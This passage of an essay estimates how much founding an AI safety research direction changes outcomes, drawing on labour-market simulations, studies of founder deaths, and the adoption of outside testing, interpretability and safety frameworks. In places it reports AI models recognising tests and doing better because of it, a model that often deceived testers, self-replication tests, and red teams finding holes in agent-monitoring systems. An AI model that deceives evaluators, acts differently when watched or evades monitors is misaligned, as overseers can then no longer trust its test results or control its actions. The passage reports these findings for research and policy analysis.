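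Suppose there are four equally important jobs and five people, who would produce 10, 8, 7, 5 and 4 units of output in any of them. The best four have the jobs and produce 30 in total. If the best person leaves, the runner-up takes over that job, the other two each move up, and the fifth person fills the last vacancy. The total falls to 24. The loss of 6 is the gap between the best person and the fifth, who is at replacement level. Comparing the best person only with the runner-up would give a loss of just 2.

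If all jobs matter equally, the losses along the chain of replacements add up to the gap between the person who left and the replacement-level person. If better people hold more important jobs, the later losses count for less, so the total is smaller than that gap but larger than the gap between the person who left and their direct successor.

A simulation gives an idea of how often each shortcut leads to the right choice. It creates two fields in which people differ in talent and jobs differ in importance, gives the most talented people the most important jobs, and multiplies talent by importance to get each person's output. It then draws one employed person at random from each field, treats the two as a single individual's prospects, and records which field that individual would choose under each view. These are the shares of 10,000 runs in which the individual would choose field A:

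| Field A compared with field B | Naive | Single comparison | Replacement | Whole world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 50% | 51% | 50% | 50% |
| More talented people | 70% | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Ten times as many people and jobs | 51% | 26% | 53% | 49% |
| Five times as many people for the same number of jobs | 68% | 56% | 56% | 57% |

If two fields are equal except that one has a tenth of the people and jobs, someone choosing between them should pick each half the time. But someone who compares themselves only with the next-best person picks the larger field just 26% of the time. The next-best person is usually almost as good in a field of 1,000 people, while the gaps between people ranked next to each other are wider in a field of 100, so everyone there looks harder to replace. This comparison leaves out the longer chain of small losses that follows when someone leaves the larger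 field.

The simulation assumes that employers always recognize the best candidates and that vacancies fill immediately, so its percentages do not describe any real labor market. But it illustrates a real loss that prospective founders are especially likely to overlook. If a researcher leaves interpretability to pursue their own idea, the field loses the difference between them and the last person hired, which can be large even when the runner-up is excellent. The researcher may miss this by reasoning that somebody nearly as good would take their place, whereas nobody else would pursue their idea.

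### Why a founder has no queue

None of these views fits a founder well, because nobody advertises a new research direction as a vacancy. An employer whose first choice declines can call the next applicant the same week, but if a founder never starts, nobody pursues the direction until someone else has the idea and acts on it. The chance that someone has replaced the founder therefore starts at zero and grows with time, faster for an obvious idea than for an obscure one.

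However, a funder who supports a new direction usually has to turn down the weakest project it would otherwise have funded. That project is the baseline for judging the grant, just as a replacement-level person is the baseline for judging the founder. Suppose the direction is worth 1 a year, the rejected project would have been worth 0.3 a year, and a rival founder would have needed the same grant. The founder then adds only 0.7 for each year by which the direction starts earlier. With three years until the deadline, the founder's impact falls from 1.6 to 1.1 for the obvious idea (λ = 0.5) and from 2.9 to 2.0 for the obscure one (λ = 0.03). The same correction applies to the time founders take from mentors and early staff.

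### What startups lose when a founder dies

To measure how much founders matter, economists have studied what happens to firms after a founder dies, since the timing of a death usually has little to do with how the firm was doing. Comparing organizations with strong founders to those with weak ones would not separate the founder's effect from the idea's, because strong founders may also choose better ideas.

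*Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (Becker and Hvide, 2022) examines how startups fared after the deaths of nearly 1,500 Norwegian entrepreneurs. According to CMA Australia's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?*, the study drew on records of 73,000 firms and defined an entrepreneur as anyone who owned at least 10% of a firm when it began. The smallest startups often closed. Larger ones mainly grew less, and their sales were on average about 60% lower than they would otherwise have been.

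An earlier version, *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?* (Becker and Hvide, 2015), covers 205 firms whose majority owner died. Becker and Hvide paired each firm with a similar one that started in the same year and kept its founder, then compared how the two changed. They expected a dip followed by a recovery, but saw no sign of recovery even four or five years later. The firms that lost their owner were also twice as likely to go bankrupt, which heirs would hardly choose, so the effect probably isn't just due to heirs closing firms that existed mainly for the owner's benefit. The largest fifth of firms in this smaller sample showed no effect, possibly because they differed too much from each other, so the evidence about larger startups comes mostly from the later data.

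In a briefing with the same title, Becker and Hvide (2015) found that, in a sample of 341 firms, firms lost 60% of their sales but only 17% of their jobs in the four years after the founder's death. The founder may have won most of the customers personally, or may have made the rest of the staff more productive. Suddenly losing a leader would disrupt any firm, but the death of a manager who had not founded the firm did less damage, which suggests that founders contribute something other managers do not.

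### What startups lose when an early employee dies

An early joiner is a non-founding employee who is present in an organization's first year. *Early Joiners and Startup Performance* (Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2023) covers about 25,000 US startups in which a founder or early joiner died aged 60 or younger during the firm's first six years. The study matches each with a startup of the same age, state and industry whose first-year team was similar in size and age.

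US payroll records do not show who founded a corporation, so Choi and colleagues used a broad definition. They counted as founders the people who were on the payroll in the first quarter and were among the three highest earners of the first year. In businesses with a sole proprietor, they counted the owner and the two highest-paid employees. Some of these "founders" were really senior staff who had founded nothing, and a few owners probably ended up among the early joiners. Both errors would make the two groups look more alike than they are. Even so, the results differ widely:

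| Who died | Employment | Revenue | Likelihood of closing within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 25% lower | 29% lower | 26% higher |
| Early joiner | 6% lower | 6% lower | 2% higher |

When an early joiner died, the firm had still not recovered ten years later. Firms also shrank after the death of someone who had joined in the second year, but that effect was gone within five years.

Founders matter most for whether a firm survives. Among firms that stayed open, employment fell by 6.9% after a founder's death and by 3.5% after an early joiner's, about a twofold difference. When firms that closed are included, the fall after a founder's death was about four times as large as after an early joiner's.

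The size of these effects depends on how one measures them. In a version from February 2023, Choi and colleagues reported that an early joiner's death cut employment by 8% and revenue by 12%, and that a founder's death cut revenue by 49%. They had used the inverse hyperbolic sine, ln(x + √(x² + 1)), which behaves like a logarithm but also works when x is zero. The trouble is that the result depends on the unit. When a firm with revenue of $1 million closes, this measure drops by 14.5 if one counts in dollars and by 7.6 if one counts in thousands of dollars. For the revision in October 2023, they measured the change from Y₀ to Y as

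(Y − Y₀) / [½(Y + Y₀)]

which equals −2 for every firm that closes, whatever the unit. The revised figures are the ones to use. Becker and Hvide's published study used the older measure, so their estimate of 60% lower sales may also be too high.

Choi and colleagues think an ordinary employee from the first year matters for so long because the first team develops a firm's routines, relationships and unwritten knowledge, and much of this stays in the heads of its members. Their example is Marissa Mayer, who joined Google as a junior programmer in 1999 and went on to shape its home page. Grief among colleagues could also explain the losses after an early employee's death, but it would probably fade within ten years, and it would not explain why firms lost more when the person who died had been better paid before joining.

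Several other findings fit the knowledge explanation. In teams of five or fewer, an early joiner's death reduced employment nearly four times as much as in larger teams, although one person is also a bigger share of a small team. The effect was about twice as large in industries that sell mainly to other businesses, where relationships with particular customers matter more. The effect of losing an early joiner grew from 6% in firms under six years old to 10% in firms aged six to eleven, while the effect of losing a founder stayed at about 25%.

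Choi and colleagues found that an early joiner's death reduced employment more in industries that employ more graduates. Each additional 10 percentage points in the share of graduates increased the loss by 1.7 points. However, they found no difference between high-tech industries and others. Research organizations employ many graduates, so their early staff may matter more than the average of 6% suggests, but the evidence is indirect.

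These figures probably overstate the difference that someone makes by accepting an early job. If first-year staff matter because of what they learn and build on the job, another person hired in the same month would have learned and built much of it too, so an organization loses less when its first-choice candidate declines than when an employee dies three years after being hired.

### Planned departures

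A sudden death leaves no time to find a good successor, whereas investors often replace founders deliberately. Ewens and Marx (2018) studied deliberate replacement in venture-backed startups in *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*. Startups that replaced a founder tended to perform worse, but this may be because investors are more likely to replace the founders of startups that are already struggling. Ewens and Marx therefore used changes in 14 US states' laws on non-compete agreements, which stop employees from moving to a competitor. These changes affected how easily a startup could hire an outside executive, whether or not it was struggling. With this method, replacing the founder appeared to improve performance.

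Both results can be true, because investors replace founders when they think somebody better is available, whereas a founder can die when nobody better is. A founder whose sudden loss would be disastrous may still not be the best person to lead the organization in its fifth year. An organization can also keep its purpose when its leaders change. Becker and Hvide describe a study by Kaplan and colleagues of 156 fast-growing companies that eventually went public. Almost none changed their line of business after receiving venture funding, although their management teams changed quite often. Because the study covered only successful companies, it shows that an idea can outlast the people who started with it, but not how often this happens.

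### Impact before and after founding

The studies of deaths at startups measure what happens inside one existing firm. They do not show whether someone else would have founded a similar firm, or whether competitors took over the lost sales.

Becker and Hvide give the example of a small restaurant whose owner chooses the location, the menu and the staff. Somebody else might then run it equally well, so the owner's death would have no effect on sales, even if the restaurant would not have existed without them. Conversely, a restaurant might close the week its owner dies, but if another opens on the same corner and serves the same customers, the neighborhood has lost very little.

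Likewise, a research founder who publishes a clear method and trains others to use it can leave later without doing much harm. That founder would look unimportant in a study of what happens after founders die, while one who kept essential knowledge private would look indispensable, even though the secrecy would probably leave the direction worse off.

The percentages from these studies therefore don't estimate λ, which concerns what would have happened if the founder had never started. They are more useful for estimating v, the value of each year of the direction, when a founder expects to leave early. Someone who plans to start an organization and hand it over after a year should allow for a lasting loss of output and a higher risk of closure, especially if there is no successor. The size of that allowance is a matter of judgment, because most firms in the data are ordinary small businesses,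 and sales and staff numbers are poor measures of research value.

### When a founder keeps others out

Effects outside the founder's own group are easier to see in science, because one can count all the papers in a subfield, including those by people who never worked with its leading figure. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, did this for 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active in research. They used software that finds papers on similar topics to define 3,076 narrow subfields around the scientists' recent work, and compared these with about 31,000 subfields around eminent scientists who were still alive.

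After a star scientist's death, papers in the subfield by former collaborators fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so their decline did not shrink the subfield. Total output rose by about 5%, though this increase could be due to chance.

Most of the newcomers were outsiders who had published little or nothing in the subfield, rather than the star's established competitors. They worked on its central topics but drew on newer research from elsewhere. Researchers who had not collaborated with the star produced 38% more papers that ranked among the most-cited 1% of all biomedical papers from their year, while the number in the least-cited quarter hardly changed.

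The stars do not seem to have blocked these outsiders deliberately. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 stars sat on the panels that review grants for the US National Institutes of Health, and only three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders did not want to challenge a famous scientist on that scientist's own subject. In support of this, papers by non-collaborators rose by 13% after the deaths of the more highly cited stars and by only about 4% after the deaths of the others.

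Some of a founder's work in a new direction may therefore displace work that others would have done, and the displaced work may be better. The earlier formula allows for this through r, the value of a rival's version relative to the founder's. But a count of rivals will miss people who stayed away because the founder was there. They leave no drafts or grant applications, and some might have brought methods from other fields that the founder's group lacks.

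It is uncertain how strongly this applies to AI safety. Azoulay and colleagues warn against extending their results to fields with a different pattern of collaboration. The stars they studied died at a median age of 61, after decades of building a reputation, and outsiders moved in gradually over several years. A new founder starts without such a reputation, and if the deadline is three years away, there is little time for a reputation to do harm. But a small field has fewer outsiders to lose, and a founder can become its best-known figure within a year or two.

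A founder's influence over funding may matter more than their fame. After a star died, papers by non-collaborators rose by 19% in subfields where the star's collaborators had received a smaller share of the public funding, compared with 9% where they had received a larger share. The difference could be due to chance, but other measures of the collaborators' influence, such as seats on grant panels, show the same pattern. Founders who advise funders on their own direction could therefore discourage outsiders without intending to. They can reduce this risk by asking funders to get a second opinion from someone outside the founders' circle.

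## How AI companies take up outside safety research

AI companies rarely explain when they first tried an outside method or why they kept it, so anyone estimating the adoption lag has to reconstruct the process from public documents.

### Five steps of adoption

A research direction can pass through five steps on its way into a company's practice. It may skip some, go through them in a different order, or stop at any of them. Much of the evidence comes from system cards, which companies publish alongside new models to describe the models' abilities and test results, and from risk reports, in which companies argue at greater length about how dangerous the models are.

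| Step | Evidence | What the evidence can hide |
|---|---|---|
| First public statement | A paper, post or launch announcement | Drafts and conversations that reached the company earlier |
| Replication | Papers by other groups, citations, shared code | Citations by people who never used the method |
| Trial inside a company | A joint paper, a section in a system card | Failed trials, which companies seldom publish |
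| Routine use | The same test in successive system cards, job posts for people to run it, risk reports | Interruptions, and tests that nobody acts on |
| Influence on a release decision | A delay or change with a stated reason | Other reasons for the same decision |

Citations are the weakest of these signs, because company researchers sometimes cite work that they never use, and engineers sometimes adopt a method without crediting its source. A job post shows that a company intends to work on a research direction, but the company may not fill the job or may move the new employee to another project.

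System cards are better evidence, but the company controls them. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to the model, its scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text for the system card. Readers of the card can see that an outside test took place, but not what, if anything, Anthropic changed in the summary.

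Even routine use may be less continuous than it looks. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had overlooked an eleven-month gap in a classifier, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's own report. The gap led Anthropic to revise its earlier assessment of chemical and biological risks. Anyone relying on its earlier documents would have counted those months as uninterrupted use.

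A company can also use a method constantly without it working well. METR lists two exercises from 2026 in which outsiders spent three weeks attacking a company's system for monitoring its own AI agents, one at Anthropic in March and one at OpenAI in October. Both found new vulnerabilities. In either case, a system card that mentioned monitoring would have been accurate but given readers little information about how easily an agent could evade it.

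Careful wording can also hide information. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares two versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praises the company for disclosing much that it could have withheld, but only on the assumption that it isn't silently leaving out the worst.

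### Outside testing of dangerous capabilities

ARC's evaluations project, which later became METR, began in 2022. OpenAI soon gave it early versions of GPT-4 and described the tests in the model's system card on 14 March 2023. ARC connected the model to tools that let it run code and delegate tasks to copies of itself. It then tested whether the model could carry out the steps needed to keep running on its own, such as earning money and setting up a copy on a new server. The early versions did badly at these tasks, but ARC could not train them further for the tasks and did not test the version that OpenAI released. OpenAI added that outside testers' participation did not mean they endorsed its release plans.

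The first company trial therefore came less than 15 months after the project began. ARC's Christiano and Barnes had both worked at OpenAI, which probably shortened the wait. Founders without such contacts would probably wait longer.

AI companies took longer to start using outside tests repeatedly. In September 2024, OpenAI's system card for its o1 models included tests by METR and Apollo Research. By the summer of 2026, outside testing was frequent. Between 26 June and 22 September, METR published summaries of its pre-release evaluations of three models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

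Meanwhile, METR had started to examine the companies' own arguments about risk. In October 2025, when Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 had been on sale for months, METR (2025) reviewed a pilot report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by the two models was very low but not negligible. The next review, in March 2026, assessed a report on Claude Opus 4.6 dated 11 February, six days after the model's release (METR, 2026). In May, METR (2026) concluded that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low.

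Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally, described in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR says it has also piloted such assessments with Amazon.

Outside reviews vary greatly in depth, even when they cover the same company and appear two weeks apart. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later, drew on extensive private data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.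 For its accompanying assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, METR had negotiated the right to tell readers when its findings depended on redacted material.

None of these reviews is known to have changed a release. In the closest documented case, Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and advised Anthropic against deploying it because it deceived people so often. Anthropic released a later version that May. But Anthropic reported that its own staff had found similar problems and believed they had largely fixed them, so the company might have made the same changes without Apollo.

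Release decisions may also be a poor measure of outside research's influence. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public release, because companies use them internally first. A review that arrives after release can still affect how a company monitors its own agents or what evidence it prepares for the next model.

### Interpretability

The Circuits project began as research inside OpenAI. Chris Olah and colleagues there published an introduction to it on 10 March 2020, arguing that people can understand the parts of a neural network and the connections between them. In one image-recognition network, they traced how a car detector combined simpler detectors for windows and wheels.

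Other groups took up the approach. In November 2022, researchers at Redwood Research, a nonprofit, described a circuit in GPT-2 that identifies which person a sentence refers to. By then Olah had co-founded Anthropic, where the work continued with research on superposition and sparse autoencoders.

In March 2025, Anthropic published a realistic trial in which its researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and four teams who did not know the objective tried to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all succeeded, some with the help of sparse autoencoders. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages, failed. The trial showed that access to a model's internals and data can help, but the successful teams could also search the training data directly, so it is hard to tell how much interpretability added.

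On 29 September 2025, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a safety assessment that, for the first time, included interpretability tests. Researchers found internal patterns linked to the model's recognition that it was being tested. When they suppressed these patterns, misbehaviour increased in some tests, which suggested that the model's good results depended partly on this recognition. Anthropic used similar methods for later models, including Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

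It is less clear how much weight such results carry. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives four arguments that the company's models lack severe hidden misalignment, and the pre-release alignment assessment supports only one of them. The others concern experience with earlier models and how Anthropic trains its models. Interpretability could be removed from the assessment without changing the overall conclusion.

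### Comparing the lags

| Step | Outside testing (began in 2022) | Months since the start | Interpretability (began in March 2020) | Months since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another group does or plans similar work | May 2023 | Up to 17 | November 2022 | 32 |
| Trial at a company | March 2023 | Up to 15 | March 2025 | 60 |
| Repeated use before releases | By September 2024 | Up to 33 | By February 2026 | Up to 71 |
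| Influence on a release | May 2025, uncertain | Up to 41 | None documented | – |

With a deadline three years away, a direction that takes as long as interpretability did would have no impact, while outside testing would still have been used for over a year and a half between its first trial and the deadline.

But the interpretability figure includes research time as well as adoption time. In 2020, researchers could trace small circuits in image models, but nobody had a method that worked on a large language model. The assessment of Sonnet 4.5 came only 16 months after Anthropic extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024, a gap about as long as ARC's wait for its first trial. Most of the delay came from making the method work, and a founder can estimate how long that will take better than whether a company will be willing to use the method.

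The people who developed interpretability also didn't have to persuade a company from outside, because they already worked at one. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, describes how AI companies and well-funded nonprofits have taken over safety research that universities might once have done. Companies could take much longer to adopt research from a university group with no company links than they did in either of these cases.

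Nobody seems to have measured adoption lags systematically. An average over famous successes would be too short because it leaves out the directions that companies never adopted. A proper study would choose a sample of directions first, then date each step and include the years that unadopted directions have been available. Suppose a company adopted four of ten directions, after one, two, three and five years, and the other six remain unadopted after five years each. The adopted ones took 2.75 years on average. But across all ten, there were four adoptions in 11 + 30 = 41 years of availability, or about 0.1 per direction per year. If that rate stays constant, the average lag is around ten years.

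### The commercial equilibrium argument

Some people in AI safety have recently argued on economic grounds that outside research may make little difference even when a company adopts it. They reason that safety research protects a company's brand and helps it avoid lawsuits and regulation, so a company that maximizes profit will fund safety until another dollar spent there earns as much as another dollar spent on capabilities. If outsiders supply some of that research for free, the company will fund less of its own.

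For example, a company might be willing to spend $100 million a year on safety research. If outsiders provide $30 million of equivalent work each year, the company can spend $70 million, be just as safe, and have $30 million more for capabilities.

The offset is not quite complete, because returns on capabilities also fall as a company spends more on them. Let the company have a budget W, of which it spends s on safety, while outsiders supply work worth x. The company chooses s to maximize

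B(s + x) + K(W − s)

where B is the commercial benefit of safety and K that of capabilities. At the best choice, B′ = K′. If x then rises slightly, total safety research rises by the fraction

K″ / (B″ + K″)

of the added work. When both benefits grow logarithmically, this fraction equals safety's share of the total spending, including the outside work. If that share is 5%, an extra $1 million of outside research adds only $50,000 to the total, and $950,000 goes to capabilities.

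This is a strong argument against doing work that a company already funds, but a weak one against work that no company would pay for, because the company has no spending of its own to cut in response. *When is AI safety research harmful* similarly suggests that empirical safety research will have less counterfactual impact than highly theoretical research that might not happen otherwise. Estimates for theoretical work still need to allow for a longer delay before companies adopt it.

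The calculation also assumes that companies adjust their budgets immediately. If a company plans its research a year ahead, outside work counts in full for that year. More importantly, the calculation assumes that a dollar of outside research is interchangeable with a dollar of company research, which is doubtful for several reasons.

Commercial incentives don't determine which method a company chooses. A company that wants customers to trust its models could pay a consultancy for a favourable audit, publish more of its own benchmark scores, or invite a critic. All of these might help its brand, but only some would reveal a dangerous model. Customers' dislike of unpredictable models explains why companies wanted something like RLHF, but not why they trained models on human comparisons instead of relying on imitation and filters.

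People who care about the outcome may also do the work better. Someone whose goal is a good score on a well-known safety test can get it by training the model to hide the problem. Suppose outside research replaces company research at a rate of 95%, as above, but the company's version would have been only 60% as good at preventing serious harm. Each unit of outside work then adds 1 − 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.43 units, almost nine times the 0.05 it would add if the two versions were equally good. The impact therefore depends heavily on a difference in quality that commercial data do not measure. The same reasoning supports taking a safety job inside a company, since the person hired instead might settle for the good score.

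Finally, research can change what companies want. A finding that models behave differently when they detect a test makes the old tests less convincing, and customers or regulators may ask for better ones. In the model, this raises the benefit B, so the company funds more safety research. Outside testing may have had this effect. In 2023 a company could omit outside tests from a system card without anyone noticing, while by 2026 four rivals had taken part in the same assessment of their internal agents. But the four companies were also responding to more capable agents and growing public concern, so ARC and METR can't be the whole reason they cooperated.

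### When fewer failures mean less effort

The second part of the argument applies even to research that would not otherwise have happened. Visible failures make companies, governments and the public more aware of the risk, so these groups put more effort into safety. Failures then become rarer, and the effort declines again. On this view, research that prevents today's visible failures partly replaces the effort those failures would have provoked.

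Events in 2026 support the first half of this cycle. After a hacking incident involving OpenAI, Hugging Face (a company that hosts AI models) and AI agents, METR investigated the agents' behaviour, and its president gave written testimony to the US Senate on 30 September. It is harder to establish whether attention fades when incidents become rarer. Some of the response may last, because companies keep the teams they have built and laws remain in force.

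The cycle also depends on people seeing the failures. A model that conceals its behaviour gives no warning, so detecting concealment better does not remove one. Outside tests can even strengthen the response by producing a warning without an accident. The second part of the argument is therefore weaker against tests that expose hidden problems than against work that only makes a model look better behaved.

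A related effect is that a safer product may encourage its maker to take more risks. Economists call this risk compensation, and the usual example is drivers who go faster in safer cars. *Notes on risk compensation* analyses it with a deliberately simple model in which the company does no safety research of its own. This separates risk compensation from the replacement of company research described above. The company chooses a level of capabilities C, and outsiders supply safety work S. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−C/S), and the company maximizes

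e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

where k is how much better it considers life without the AI system than a catastrophe. Setting the derivative to zero gives C = S − k, or C = 0 if S is less than k. With k = 1:

| Safety work (S) | Capabilities chosen (C) | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% |

In this case, more safety work makes catastrophe more likely, because it leads the company to build something it would otherwise have considered too dangerous. With k = 0, the chance of survival stays at 37% no matter how much safety work outsiders do.

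These results are extreme because the model puts no limit on how much the company gains from greater capabilities. In air travel, the gains are limited. Early safety improvements led to more crashes in total, because nobody would have flown regularly in aircraft as dangerous as the first prototypes. Later improvements made each flight much safer, and airlines had little to gain from flying more recklessly. *Notes on risk compensation* does not claim that the effect is large for AI, and nobody has measured it. The possibility still gives a founder reason to ask what a company would do with a model once the new method made it seem safe enough to release.

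### Uptake as evidence of impact

The speed of adoption alone is weak evidence of a founder's counterfactual impact. A company may adopt a profitable method within weeks because its own staff were about to develop it. The money and staff time a company spends on adoption, and the delays and disclosures it accepts, matter more.

| | High commercial value | Low commercial value or a net cost |
|---|---|---|
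| Fast uptake | Weak evidence of impact. The company probably wanted something similar already. | Strong evidence, if no law or public pressure explains it. |
| Slow uptake | Mixed evidence. Either the method was not ready or companies had overlooked it. | Moderate evidence once uptake happens. Something changed, and the founder may or may not have caused it. |

RLHF belongs in the top left. OpenAI could use it to sell a better product, so its use in InstructGPT does not show that the company needed the founders' early work on RLHF. Interpretability is harder to place, because the same tools can help engineers fix ordinary faults and help auditors look for deception. If a company uses them only to fix faults, that is little evidence of whether it would have paid to look for deception.

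A founder can move a direction toward the left-hand column. *AI safety needs startups* recommends turning research into a product, because managers who do not understand the research or believe in the risk can still approve a purchase. That may shorten the adoption lag considerably. It also attracts rivals who want to make money from the same idea, so the founder should expect λ to rise as the lag falls.

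Outside reviews of risk reports look like the best candidate for the top right. Publishing a critic's doubts about its own safety case has an obvious downside for a company, yet Anthropic invited METR back after the critical review of May 2026. But Anthropic may also have gained from doing so. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR's staff examined Anthropic's data from mid-August to late October, while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. METR takes no payment for its work, although companies give it access to their models and free use of them. An independent assessment may help a company about to face investors more than the published criticism hurts it.

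Anthropic also redacted information that could help competitors, which limited what it gave up by cooperating. Its cooperation is therefore stronger evidence of METR's influence than adopting a profitable training method would be, but weaker than if Anthropic had let METR publish everything or had delayed a model because of the findings. To estimate METR's impact, one would still need to know whether Anthropic would have given another critic similar access if METR had not existed.

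## How safety frameworks passed into law

A company can abandon a voluntary practice at any time, so the founders of a research direction often hope that regulators will require what they propose. The best-documented case of this happening in AI safety is the safety framework, a company's published policy linking dangerous AI capabilities to required safeguards. A small research group proposed such policies in 2023, and by July 2026 three US states had passed laws requiring them.

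### From a research group to company policy

The group was ARC Evals, later renamed METR. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, published on 26 September 2023, asks each developer to state which capabilities it can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue. For example, a developer might test whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. If the model could, the developer would have to prevent users from getting that help and protect the model from theft. Without strong enough security, it would have to stop developing further models with this ability.

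A good policy would have five parts:

- **Limits:** which test results would show that it is unsafe to continue.
- **Protections:** which safeguards the developer needs for its current models.
- **Evaluation:** how the developer will catch warning signs in time.
- **Response:** whether the developer is prepared to pause if capabilities pass the limits before protections improve.
- **Accountability:** how outsiders can check and criticize what the developer does.

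ARC Evals designed the policies for companies, but hoped they would also be a "testbed" for later regulation.

Anthropic had published its own policy a week earlier, on 19 September. In the announcement, Anthropic (2023) credited ARC Evals with "originating and spearheading" the framework that inspired it. In the policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to pause scaling or delay new models whenever its safety measures fell behind. ARC Evals had been advising the company before the policy came out, so the publication dates are misleading about who influenced whom, and the adoption lag has to be counted from an unknown earlier date.

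OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Neither company used ARC Evals' name for the policy, but both set capability thresholds in advance and linked them to safeguards. In later versions quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), OpenAI says it will not deploy models that reach a "High capability threshold" until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "Critical Capability Levels".

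### From voluntary commitments to statute

On 21 May 2024, the UK and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had signed commitments at a summit in Seoul. Four more joined later. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) commits each company to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The companies also promised to set thresholds for "intolerable" risk and, in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

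The European Union published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it must define "systemic risk tiers" based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They must also take measures to keep these risks "acceptable", according to an excerpt published by the Future of Life Institute (2025).

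California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies most strictly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes their approach to "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

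*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, covers two similar state laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 also requires independent audits. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls it the first state law to require such audits every year, starting in 2028.

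| Document | Date | Months after ARC Evals' proposal | What remains of the idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | September 2023 | 0 | A commitment to pause when safeguards fall behind |
| OpenAI's framework | December 2023 | 3 | Thresholds that can block deployment |
| Google DeepMind's framework | May 2024 | 8 | "Critical Capability Levels" |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | 8 | "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" |
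| EU Code of Practice | July 2025 | 21 | "systemic risk tiers" |
| California's SB 53 takes effect | January 2026 | 27 | "defining and assessing thresholds" |
| New York's RAISE Act takes effect | January 2027 | 39 | A published framework |
| Audits begin under Illinois's SB 315 | 2028 | At least 51 | Outside checks on the developer |

If the deadline is three years away, a proposal that took as long as California's law to take effect would be in force for only the last nine months. The law would bring an obscure idea (λ = 0.03) forward by 0.74 years and an obvious one (λ = 0.5) by 0.63 years, so the idea's originality would hardly matter. Audits on Illinois's timetable would start more than a year after the deadline. A founder with a short deadline therefore has to rely mainly on what companies do before any law requires it.

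### Rival sources of the idea

ARC Evals was not the only group asking companies for safety policies in 2023. In July, leading companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing and security. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), published that October, describes nine processes and notes that many companies had committed to six of them in July. "Responsible capability scaling", which includes thresholds and preparations to pause, is not among those six. ARC Evals therefore deserves little credit for companies testing and securing their models, but the July commitments do not explain the thresholds.

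The UK government also pressed companies directly. In September 2023, the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked them to publish their safety policies before the November summit at Bletchley Park. Six companies did so on 27 October, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. In its reply, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic praises the government for advocating such policies, adds that it wants all developers to adopt them, and writes that "this motivated the publication" of its own policy. "This" could refer to the government's advocacy or to Anthropic's own view. The September policy is better evidence of its motives, since Anthropic wrote it before it was replying to a government. That policy credits Paul Christiano and ARC Evals first, but also mentions emerging government proposals in the UK, EU and US.

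Parts of the idea are much older. Anthropic modelled its safety levels loosely on US government rules for handling dangerous biological materials, and compared its policy to safety testing in the car and aviation industries. Its *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* also draws on risk management in "other high-consequence industries". The UK paper suggests that companies might accept a risk only after reducing it to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", a standard that Britain's nuclear regulator also uses. Some critics thought AI companies should have followed these traditions more closely. *Responsible Scaling Policies* (elifland, 2023) links to a post from the debate called *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*.

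ARC Evals' contribution was to apply these older ideas to AI. It proposed tests for particular dangerous abilities, and safeguards that would take effect if a test found them, before anyone was harmed. Someone familiar with nuclear safety could have proposed the same thing, perhaps with stricter limits on the probability of an accident.

### Separating influence from coincidence

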